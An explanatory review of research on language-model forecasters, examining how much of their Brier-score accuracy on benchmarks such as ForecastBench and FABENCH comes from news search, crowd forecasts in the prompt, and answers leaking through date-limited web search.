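# How much of language models' forecasting accuracy comes from news search and crowd forecasts

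## How a language-model forecast is made and scored

A language-model forecaster is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that gives a probability for a future event, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will raise its interest rate this month. Researchers usually compare these systems with people, using either a crowd forecast or the median forecast of superforecasters. A crowd forecast is a prediction-market price or the combined prediction of a forecasting platform's users. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

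In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its public benchmark. The leaderboard behind that announcement lets forecasters see a crowd forecast on half of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, points out that the superforecasters saw it too. The comparison therefore treats both groups alike, but it doesn't show how much of either group's accuracy comes from the crowd forecast.

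### From question to probability

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 yes-or-no questions to eight recent language models. One question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Along with the question, each model received the rule for settling it, an "as-of" date of 1 July, and an instruction to use nothing published on or after that date. The model had to return a probability between 0 and 1 and a short rationale.

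A model without tools has only what it learned before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI gives a cutoff of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the Korean question, the models without tools extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83.

News search gives the model information published between the cutoff and the forecast date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the simpler design in its first tests. In this design, a language model writes queries for a news service, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest for the forecasting prompt. In agentic search, the forecasting model picks its own queries, reads the results and searches again. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 100 searches and page reads per question; with every source available, DeepSeek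 V4.1 Flash made about 33 and Claude Opus 5.5 about four. For the Korean question, search found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation. Every model cut its probability of a hold to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised the rate.

A crowd forecast is the other common input. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude it by blocking prediction-market sites and telling the models to ignore market probabilities. Other tests include it in the prompt.

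The model then turns all this into a single probability. Depending on the prompt, it either answers straight away or first follows a set procedure and writes out its reasoning in a "scratchpad". Many systems then adjust the result outside the model by averaging several forecasts or by recalibrating, which means fitting a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and using it to correct new ones.

The model could have arrived at a probability of 0.30 for a hold in several ways. It may have found a recent fact, such as the split vote. It may have repeated economists who already expected a rise, or copied a market price that had already moved. Or it may have worked out the committee's likely decision from the members' votes and the pressures on them. Blocking the market sites makes copying a price less likely in this case, but the forecast would get the same score however the model produced it. The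 general question is how much of language models' forecasting accuracy comes from each of these methods.

### The Brier score and the Brier Index

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Korean question, where the hold did not happen, a forecast of 0.83 scored 0.69 and a forecast of 0.30 scored 0.09.

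The score rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A forecaster can remove the first term only by learning more about the event. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

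Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A higher index is better, and always saying 50% scores 50. The Brier score equals (1 − index/100)². Because the index uses the square root of the Brier score, the same fall in the Brier score adds more index points for a good forecaster than for a poor one.

| Brier score | Brier Index | Index points gained if the Brier score falls by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
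| 0.16 | 60.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 68.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 71.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 80.0 | 2.7 |

*AI Forecasting in 2026*, which synthesizes outside research and tournament results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that recalibrating bots' forecasts, without extra news or a crowd forecast, improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of every question but scores only 51 on the index, so an index of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. If the index is computed on a single question, a forecaster can also expect a higher score by giving a more extreme probability than they believe. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before converting the average to the index, so forecasters rank the same as they would by average Brier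 score.

Comparing scores across different sets of questions can be misleading, because some sets are easier to predict. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a forecaster who knows only that 5% of the events asked about happen, and says 5% every time, expects a Brier score of 0.0475. That is an index of about 78 with no insight into any particular case. ForecastBench's entrants answer different questions in different months, so the benchmark adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions.

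Suppose a market puts an event at 80%, the model alone would forecast 60%, and the event happens. The market price scores 0.04 and the model's own forecast scores 0.16, or 80 and 60 on the index. A model that copies the price also scores 0.04, without any judgment of its own. A model that moves only halfway to the price, to 70%, improves its score to 0.09.

If the event had not happened, a forecaster who copied the market's 80% would have scored worse (0.64) than one who said 60% (0.36), so a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. But if events priced at 80% happen 80% of the time, copying the price gives a better average score on them (0.16) than saying 60% (0.20).

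### Why a market price is a strong forecast

In a prediction market, a contract might pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. At a price of 80 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 90% expects to make ten cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up, while a trader who believes the chance is 70% sells and pushes it down. Traders move the price when they bet on new facts or better readings of known ones, so it comes to reflect more than any single trader knows. Platforms without trading get part of the same benefit by combining many people's predictions, because individual errors partly cancel.

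On 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the market price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, or about 72 on the Brier index. The price from ten days earlier scored 0.0843, or 71. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

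Some of that accuracy reflects easy questions. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. The quality of a price also depends on how much trading is behind it. Among the 33 questions that Wang and colleagues took from the prediction market Polymarket, lifetime trading volume ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400. With so little trading, a price may reflect the opinion of a few people.

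### ForecastBench's two types of question

ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks. In the October 2025 version, each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, and the two halves count equally towards the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

Market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by a set date. Software generates the dataset questions by filling templates from data series, such as share prices, inflation expectations or counts of riots. A typical one is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average. The same question can be asked with several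 end dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

The organisers build the question set ten days before forecasts are due and record the crowd forecast on each market question at that time, which is called the freeze value. For dataset questions, they instead provide the latest figure from the data series, which is not a forecast. Models on the Baseline leaderboard do not see the crowd forecast for market questions. Those on the Tournament leaderboard may see it and may use any other aid. Bastani and colleagues found that some models return the crowd forecast almost unchanged.

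In the original design, until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. If the market in the example above still stood at 80%, the copied forecast would score 0, the best possible score, and the independent forecast of 60% would score 0.04.

Both types of question have drawbacks as tests of judgment about people. Market questions are often about what a government, court or company will decide, but each comes with a crowd forecast that a model can copy. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, but Paleka and colleagues observe that they follow a few templates and mostly require extrapolating a time series.

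### Live tests and backtests

ForecastBench is a live test, in which forecasters submit their predictions before the event. The tournament in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* is another, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions between January and April 2026. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus reports that a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions as a human benchmark. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard because nobody can look up an outcome that does not exist yet. However, live testing is slow, and each period brings different questions. A model with web access can also look up crowd forecasts, such as current market prices.

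A backtest uses questions that have already resolved and limits the model to information from before a past date. The Korean question came from a backtest. Researchers can score the forecasts immediately and ask every model the same questions, but they have to keep later information from the model. Search can return text written after the cutoff date (an outcome leak), and the model's training data can contain the answer.

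Stated cutoffs only partly protect against that second problem. Developers publish them to warn users that answers may be out of date, and later stages of training can include more recent material. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 for the date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. They recommend using only events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or only events after the model's release.

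Wang and colleagues could not follow the stricter rule, because seven of their eight main models came out after 1 July 2026. Instead, they checked how the models did without search. The best reached an index of 55.0, only five points above the score for always forecasting 50%, so the models probably had not memorized most of the outcomes. It is harder to rule out this way that they remembered a few.

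### What an ablation shows

An ablation measures how accuracy changes when one input is removed and everything else stays the same. Karger and colleagues designed their first tests to allow this, running models with a scratchpad prompt alone, with news added, with the freeze value added, and with both added.

The result is the marginal value of an input, given the others present. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 with neither news nor price, 0.15 with news, 0.12 with the price and 0.115 with both (invented figures). News improves the score by 0.05 without the price but by only 0.005 with it. The price improves it by 0.08 without news and by 0.035 with it. Adding both inputs improves the score by 0.085, which is less than the sum of their separate effects (0.13) and more than the sum of their effects when the other is already present (0.04). The effects overlap because traders read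 the news too, so much of what a search would find is already reflected in the price. A small effect from removing news can therefore mean that the news was useless or that the model got the same information from another source.

The measurement is also specific to the model and search tool used. A poor search engine will make news look worthless even when good reporting is available. Small differences can be noise. Wang and colleagues give 95% intervals for the difference between two ways of searching, based on the 233 questions that all eight models answered in every setting. For a single model, these intervals are between about two and more than five index points wide.

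Turning off a model's search tool and leaving the crowd's price out of the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons in public since May 2023. A model trained on those pages could still repeat the crowd's view.

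## How much searching the news improves accuracy

News search usually improves language models' forecasting accuracy, but the gain varies widely between tests. In three backtests, search improved the Brier score by 0.009, 0.020 and 0.031. In ForecastBench's first round, adding news to the prompt usually made the leading models slightly less accurate. In a small live test in August 2025, search improved the score by 0.26. These tests used different models, questions and search tools, so comparing their results requires some care.

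### GPT-4 with a fixed search

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting system built around GPT-4 and tests it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions opened after 1 June 2023, and the main model's training cutoff was April 2023. Without search, most of the 14 models tested did about as badly as always answering 50%, or worse. The best had a Brier score of 0.208, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

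The system searches in a fixed sequence. A language model writes search queries, some based directly on the question and others on sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries cover polls, and the others cover topics such as campaign finance or the economy. The system sends the queries to two news services. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the articles with low ratings and summarises the rest. GPT-4 then forecasts from the 15 most relevant summaries and cannot retrieve more.

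Halawi and colleagues simulated forecasts at up to five dates for each question, most of them early in the period it was open. A question open for 70 days, about the average, got forecasts roughly 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after it opened. The search covered only articles published since the question opened, so the earliest forecasts could use only a few days of news.

GPT-4 scored 0.186 with this search and 0.206 without it. The difference of 0.020 is about 2.3 points on the Brier Index. Search also raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% from 66.6% to 70.6%. The standard error on each score is 0.002, although Halawi and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the uncertainty. The crowd forecast scored 0.149, so search closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd.

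The full system did even better, at 0.179, but it included a version of GPT-4 with extra training on forecasts that had beaten the crowd. For that training, Halawi and colleagues kept only forecasts within 15 percentage points of the crowd's and averaged each target with the crowd forecast, so some of the extra 0.007 improvement may come from the crowd. Comparing 0.206 with 0.186 is a better measure of what search adds because neither score includes this version.

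Finding more articles did not clearly help the system relative to the crowd. On the questions used for tuning, the system improved relative to the crowd as the number of relevant articles grew. On the test questions, the system's score improved from 0.179 overall to 0.175 on questions with at least five relevant articles, but the crowd's score also improved, from 0.149 to 0.142. Events with a lot of press coverage may be easier to predict.

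### News in ForecastBench's first round

Karger and colleagues used the same search procedure in ForecastBench's first round in July 2024, and it did not improve accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model in that round, scored 0.122 with the freeze values (crowd forecasts or latest data figures) in its prompt and a slightly worse 0.127 when news was added. It scored 0.136 with neither.

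The models also answered a larger set of 1,000 questions, half of which were about combinations of two events. The table compares each model's score when it was given only freeze values with its score when it was also given news. All scores are for the scratchpad prompt.

| Model | Question set | Freeze values only | News added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 questions | 0.122 | 0.127 |
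| GPT-4o | 200 questions | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,000 questions | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 questions | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 questions | 0.134 | 0.139 |

On the smaller set, each score has a 95% interval of about 0.02 either way, so a change of 0.004 or 0.005 could be due to chance. On the larger set, the intervals are about 0.006 either way, and all three models did worse with news. Claude's score there worsened by 0.020, which is as large as the improvement Halawi and colleagues had measured from the same procedure.

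In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues entered an ensemble of 12 language models in a forecasting tournament. They also found no evidence that internet access improved the forecasts, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). However, Karger and colleagues note that the tournament had few questions, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 0.02.

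### Fixed and agentic search compared

Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, thought weak search partly explained these null results. In their system, the AIA Forecaster, ten copies of a model search and forecast independently. A supervisor model then runs further searches to look into their disagreements, and a final step recalibrates the answer. To isolate the effect of search, they switched off the supervisor and the recalibration. They tested OpenAI's o3 on the 200 questions from ForecastBench's first round that people had also answered. These give 498 forecasts, because each dataset question has several end dates.

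In the fixed search, the model reads the question and writes three queries. Software runs them and puts the results into a new prompt, which the model uses to make its forecast. Because the model writes all the queries before seeing any results, it can't adjust its search based on what it reads.

In agentic search, the model can use each result to choose its next query, and it keeps searching until it is ready to give a probability. On the Bank of Korea question, its first query might find a report that the committee had split at its last meeting. The model could then look up who had dissented and whether the governor had said anything since. With fixed search, it would find the governor's remarks only if one of its original three queries covered them.

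Alur and colleagues tried both procedures with two commercial search services, which they call Search-A and Search-B. Search-A gives direct answers to questions in ordinary language. Search-B returns web pages, and the researchers suspect that a smaller share of that text is relevant.

| Search | Brier score | Improvement over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 | – |
| Search-B, fixed | 0.1217 | 0.0013 |
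| Search-B, agentic | 0.1182 | 0.0048 |
| Search-A, fixed | 0.1174 | 0.0056 |
| Search-A, agentic | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |

Switching from fixed to agentic search improved the score by 0.0034 with either service, and switching from Search-B to Search-A improved it by about 0.0043 with either procedure. Fixed queries with Search-A therefore scored better than agentic search with Search-B. Fixed queries with Search-B scored barely better than no search, so a researcher who had tried only that combination could reasonably have concluded that news doesn't help.

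Even the best search improved the score by only 0.009, or 1.3 points on the Brier Index. Averaging ten forecasts instead of taking one improved it from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and adding the supervisor and recalibration improved it further, to 0.1076. Together these steps gained 0.0106, about as much as the best search, although some of that gain comes from the supervisor's own searches.

In the other ablations, small differences between single runs deserve little weight, because a model can give quite different probabilities for the same question on different runs. It searches differently each time, and its answers are partly random. Alur and colleagues found that scores based on one run per question varied considerably even over 1,610 questions. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions misses this variation.

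### A live test in August 2025

Alur and colleagues also ran their system on markets that were still open. On each of seven nights from 15 to 21 August 2025, they drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 on a prediction-market platform. The system forecast each question with and without search. The researchers kept market prices out of the prompt and blocked the main prediction-market sites.

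By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The market price scored 0.1111, which is too close to the system's score with search to tell which was more accurate from 64 questions.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the system without search often gave high probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen. One likely reason is that o3 had no information about the previous year, since OpenAI gives its training cutoff as 31 May 2024, more than 14 months before the test.

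The choice of questions may have further lowered accuracy. All 64 markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts. Halawi and colleagues point out that when a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, it resolves early only if the event happens. A sample of markets that closed quickly can therefore contain unusually many events that happened sooner than expected, and a model without recent news would tend to give such events a low probability.

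Recalibration, the full system's last step, could have increased the penalty. It moves forecasts away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. For example, it turns a forecast of 30% into about 19%. If the event then happens, the score for that question worsens from 0.49 to 0.66. The step helps only when the forecast is already on the right side of 50%. Alur and colleagues switched it off when comparing search methods, but they don't mention doing so for the live test.

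They also compared the forecasts on all 1,750 sampled questions with the market price at the time. The mean squared difference from the price was 0.0910 without search and 0.0522 with it, so the typical gap fell from about 30 percentage points to 23. This change is much smaller than the one on the 64 closed markets, and it measures agreement with traders, not accuracy. Search clearly helped in this test, but 0.26 is a poor guide to how much it would help on a more typical set of questions.

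### Eight models on the same 287 questions

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons on FABENCH, the benchmark that contains the Korean interest-rate question. Language models wrote 254 of its 287 questions, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. About half of the questions concern finance or the economy, and the rest cover topics such as health, technology, sport and the weather. The questions' deadlines fall between two days and six months after the forecast date of 1 July 2026, with a median of 62 days.

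Many of the questions are about whether a figure will beat a recent value. One was whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the quarter before. For a share price, the threshold was the closing price on 30 June. General knowledge doesn't help much with these questions, because the threshold is usually close to what anyone would expect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes were visible when the questions were written, which may have influenced the choice of events.

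In the full search setting, up to half of the results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The rest come from a live web search, after another model screens the pages for later information. Each result shows up to 500 characters, and the forecasting model can open a page to read more. The table gives scores on the Brier Index. Tool calls include both searches and page reads, and the model can make up to 100 per question.

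| Model | No tools | Full search | Gain | Tool calls per question | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 33.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 25.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
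| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

All eight models improved with news search, by an average of 3.4 index points. Converted to Brier scores, the average improved from 0.221 to 0.190. Each model forecast each question only once per setting, so the individual gains are less certain than the overall pattern.

The models could predict little about these questions without search. Since 62% of the questions resolved yes, a forecaster who knew that share in advance and gave 62% every time would have scored 0.236. The models' average score without tools was only 0.015 better. Even with search, much remained unpredictable. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model, had about 31% less error with search than a constant 50% forecast, compared with about 17% less without tools.

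On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, every model without search did worse than the market price, by 1.8 to 10.8 index points. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

Models that opened more pages tended to gain more accuracy from search. The rank correlation between pages opened and accuracy gained was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both measures. Accuracy without tools was only weakly correlated with the gain (0.24). Kimi K3 ranked second to last without tools but came within about a point of the leader with search. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first without tools, opened less than one page per question, and ranked fourth with search.

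Making a model read more might not improve its forecasts. The comparison covers only eight models, and they differ in much more than how many pages they open. Qwen3.8-27B opened nearly as many pages as GPT-6 Astra but gained little more than half as much. GPT-6 Astra's own results also suggest that most of the gain comes from the first few searches. When it could search only the archive, it made about three tool calls per question and rarely opened a page, yet it gained 3.2 points. With full search, it made three times as many calls, opened ten times as many pages and gained 4.1 points.

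Extra reading also takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 970,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with full search, counting text again each time the model reread it. Claude Opus 5.5 processed about 55,000 and scored half an index point lower.

### Why the gains differ

The next table puts the main results on the same scale. The last column gives the improvement as a share of the score without search.

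| Test | Search | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Improvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, platform questions from 2023–24 | Fixed | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.020 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ForecastBench, with freeze values | Fixed | 0.122 | 0.127 | −0.005 | −4% |
| o3, same ForecastBench questions | Agentic | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 7% |
| o3, live markets that closed quickly | Agentic | 0.361 | 0.100 | 0.261 | 72% |
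| Average of eight models, FABENCH | Agentic | 0.221 | 0.190 | 0.031 | 14% |

The two ForecastBench rows average scores differently, so they are less comparable than they look. Karger and colleagues give market and dataset questions equal weight, while Alur and colleagues average over all 498 forecasts, 422 of which are on dataset questions. Alur and colleagues' method would change Claude's score from 0.122 to 0.133.

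The gains vary partly because some forecasts had more error to remove. In the three backtests where search helped, it reduced error by 0.009 to 0.031, but as a share of the starting error the reductions fall in a narrower range, from 7% to 14%. Different starting scores don't explain the negative result or the live test.

### Time since the training cutoff

Search should improve accuracy more the longer ago a model's training data ended, because the model has missed more news. The two tests of o3 fit this idea. Search helped far more on the live markets, which came more than 14 months after the model's stated cutoff, than on the ForecastBench questions, which came about seven weeks after it. The exact intervals are uncertain because Alur and colleagues give the cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. The two tests also used different questions, so the comparison can't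 show how much of the difference is due to time.

The FABENCH models offer another check, since they all faced the same questions on the same date. Claude Opus 5.5 has the latest cutoff, June 2026, and gained 2.4 points from search. The two GPT-6 models have an April cutoff and gained 4.1 each. A later cutoff should mean a smaller gain, but Claude also searched much less. GLM 5.3 gained only 3.0 points, although its training data, which Wang and colleagues estimate to end in late 2025, left out the most news. Claude's result suggests that search does more than supply recent news, because its training data left out at most a month of it. Search could also supply details that the model had never learned or could not recall.

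Wang and colleagues also ran some of the same models on earlier questions. On 232 questions dated 1 March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 1.5 points when it searched the archive and 0.6 when it searched the web. On the July questions, it gained 3.5 points with the archive and 4.7 with the web. They estimate that the model's training data ends in early 2026, so in March a search would have found little news from after that date.

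The March run also differed in that it used an older version of the search environment, allowed only 20 tool calls per question, and included some outcomes that were ten months away. The results for other models are less striking. On a separate set of 300 Polymarket questions from March, with up to 50 tool calls, Qwen3.8-27B gained 2.3 points from the archive, compared with 2.5 in July. GLM 5.3 gained 1.6 in March and 2.6 in July.

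A cleaner test would ask one model the same kinds of questions at several points after its training cutoff, with the same search tools each time. It is reasonable to expect search to help more as time passes, but these tests don't show how fast the benefit grows.

### The quality of the search

The evidence on search quality is more direct, because Alur and colleagues kept the model and the questions the same. The best combination of search service and search procedure improved the score by 0.0090, about seven times as much as the worst (0.0013). Estimates of how much news improves accuracy therefore depend partly on how well the system finds it.

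Accuracy also depends on how well the forecasting model uses what it finds. Alur and colleagues ran several models in the same system on 1,610 questions from a prediction-market platform. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.124 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.149. That gap is larger than the whole effect of search in their ForecastBench test, although some of it would probably exist without search.

Poor search cannot fully explain the null result in ForecastBench's first round, though. Karger and colleagues took their procedure from Halawi and colleagues, who had measured a gain of 0.020 with it. The most obvious other explanations are differences in the questions and in the information already in the prompt.

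### The type of question

On the 76 market questions in ForecastBench's first round, agentic search without prices improved o3's score by 0.031, from 0.116 to 0.085. The gain over all 498 forecasts was 0.009, which implies a gain of about 0.005 on the 422 dataset forecasts. That estimate is rough, because the 0.031 and 0.009 figures may come from slightly different versions of the system, but it suggests that search helped several times as much on market questions.

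This is because a news report can settle whether a company will launch a product this month, but is much less likely to help predict whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next 30 days or whether a chess player's rating will rise. ForecastBench also gives the model the latest figure in the data series, which is often the most useful recent fact.

If so, the gains in different tests are more consistent than they first appear. On questions about particular events or announcements, search improved the Brier score by 0.020 for GPT-4, by 0.031 for o3 and by an average of 0.031 for the eight FABENCH models. The low figure of 0.009 comes from a set made up mostly of data-series questions. In FABENCH, the average gain also varied by subject, from 6.3 index points on technology to a small loss on geopolitics.

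News search probably also helps more when a question resolves soon, because today's news is more useful for predicting next week than next year. The live markets that showed the largest gain closed within days, whereas ForecastBench's first round included outcomes up to six months away.

### A price already in the prompt

Both of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ForecastBench runs included the crowd forecast on market questions. Since prices already reflect much of the news, including the crowd forecast could hide a benefit from searching.

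Halawi and colleagues combined GPT-4's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. The combination scored 0.150 when GPT-4 had no search and 0.148 when it did, so the gain from search was 0.002 instead of 0.020. Much of that drop occurred because GPT-4 had only a fifth of the weight, so any improvement in its forecasts would have had a small effect on the combination.

But the crowd forecast explains only part of the null result. News also didn't help Claude on dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast: its score worsened from 0.138 to 0.142 on the smaller set and from 0.169 to 0.184 on the larger one. News did little for models without freeze values, too. On the smaller set, no model with news but without freeze values reached the top ten, where tenth place was 0.137, while Claude with neither scored 0.136.

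The market questions provide the best comparison, because Claude and o3 answered the same 76, both with the crowd forecast in the prompt. Adding news by fixed search worsened Claude's score from 0.107 to 0.112, while agentic search improved o3's from 0.103 to 0.075. So search can still help when the prompt includes the crowd forecast, and the results most likely differ because o3 is the better model and had the better search tool. But Claude's news search took place in July 2024, before the outcomes were known, while o3 searched in 2025, when many of the answers were already online.

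## How much of the measured gain from search is leaked answers

In any backtest that uses live web search, as o3's did, the model can find answers that are already online. Researchers limit the search to pages from before the forecast date, but some of those pages contain later information. These leaks could be large enough to explain all the gains that backtests have measured. But in the test with the strongest safeguards, about four fifths of the gain remained when models could search only pages saved before the forecast date.

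### How later information gets past a date limit

A date limit relies on the date the search engine recorded for a page, but the reader gets the page as it is today. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this lets later information through. One of its questions, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A search limited to earlier pages returned a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the leak.

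A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Even pages that haven't changed can leak later information through their ranking, because today's search results reflect which old subjects later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date only gained that association in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology.

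Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering out pages with later information can also create bias. Suppose an article from May predicted that a merger would fail, and in July the publisher added a note that the merger had gone through. A filter that removes the article because of the note also removes a wrong prediction that might have misled someone forecasting in May, so the model looks more accurate than it would have been then.

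### How common leaks are and how much they help

El Lahib and colleagues tested the date limits of two search engines on resolved Metaculus questions, setting the limit to the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
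| Pages with information from after the limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a major leak on at least one page | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with the answer revealed on at least one page | 41% | 55% |

The last row may be somewhat too high. In a sample of 134 pages that people also rated, the model marked 23 as revealing the answer. The human raters agreed on 18 and rated the other five as major leaks. Each question has 100 pages, and one such mistake is enough to add the question to the count. A forecaster that reads only a few of those pages would miss many of the leaks.

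The researchers measured the effect on accuracy by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The model had a Brier score of 0.244 without search and 0.242 with pages free of later information. It scored 0.108 when given only the pages that contained major leaks or the answer itself, about five per question. The difference of 0.134 between leaky and clean pages is more than four times the largest gain in the three backtests where search helped (0.031) and about 15 times the smallest (0.009).

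This gap overstates the effect of leaks in an ordinary backtest, where many questions have no such page and the model sees leaks mixed in with other results. The experiment also doesn't show that news without leaks is useless, because the clean pages contained nothing from after the question opened, and GPT-4's search in the test by Halawi and colleagues covered that period. Removing the leaky pages may also have removed some of the most relevant ones.

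Still, we can use the result to estimate roughly how common leaks would have to be to explain the gain from search. The leaky pages reduced the model's error by about 55%. Leaks with the same effect elsewhere could account for the whole gain if they affected about 13% of o3's ForecastBench questions, 18% of GPT-4's questions or 25% of FABENCH's questions. All three shares are well below the 41% of questions for which Google returned the answer.

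*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured the gain from date-limited search with and without a check for leaks. The check splits the model's written reasoning into separate claims, looks up when each became public, and bases the final forecast only on those that were public before the date limit. The table shows the improvement in Brier score on 1,942 questions.

| Model | Gain from search, no check | Gain from search, with check |
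|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

The check removed about a fifth of Qwen's gain, two fifths of Kimi's and all of Claude's, although Claude's gain was very small. These questions had resolved before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training. This kind of leak, the subject of *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), makes a model look more accurate than it is. It can also hide a benefit from search by raising the score the model gets without search.

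Zhang and colleagues also tested another 827 questions, which resolved after the cutoffs. They reran the model with different subsets of claims to estimate how much each claim influenced the forecast. Claims based on later information accounted for 17% to 19% of the total influence with unchecked search and less than 1% without search.

### The audit of the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues checked their own system for leaks by having a language model read the search results and the passages the forecaster cited, and flag signs of information from after the date limit. One search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a limit of July 2024, returned the share price from July 2025 because the web page had a live price display. Another, about a chess player's rating, returned the current version of his Wikipedia page, which included a tournament from 2025. The researchers blocked several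 sources of this kind, such as share-price histories and weather records.

The judge flagged 236 of 4,411 search results, or 5.35%. The researchers then checked 502 results by hand.

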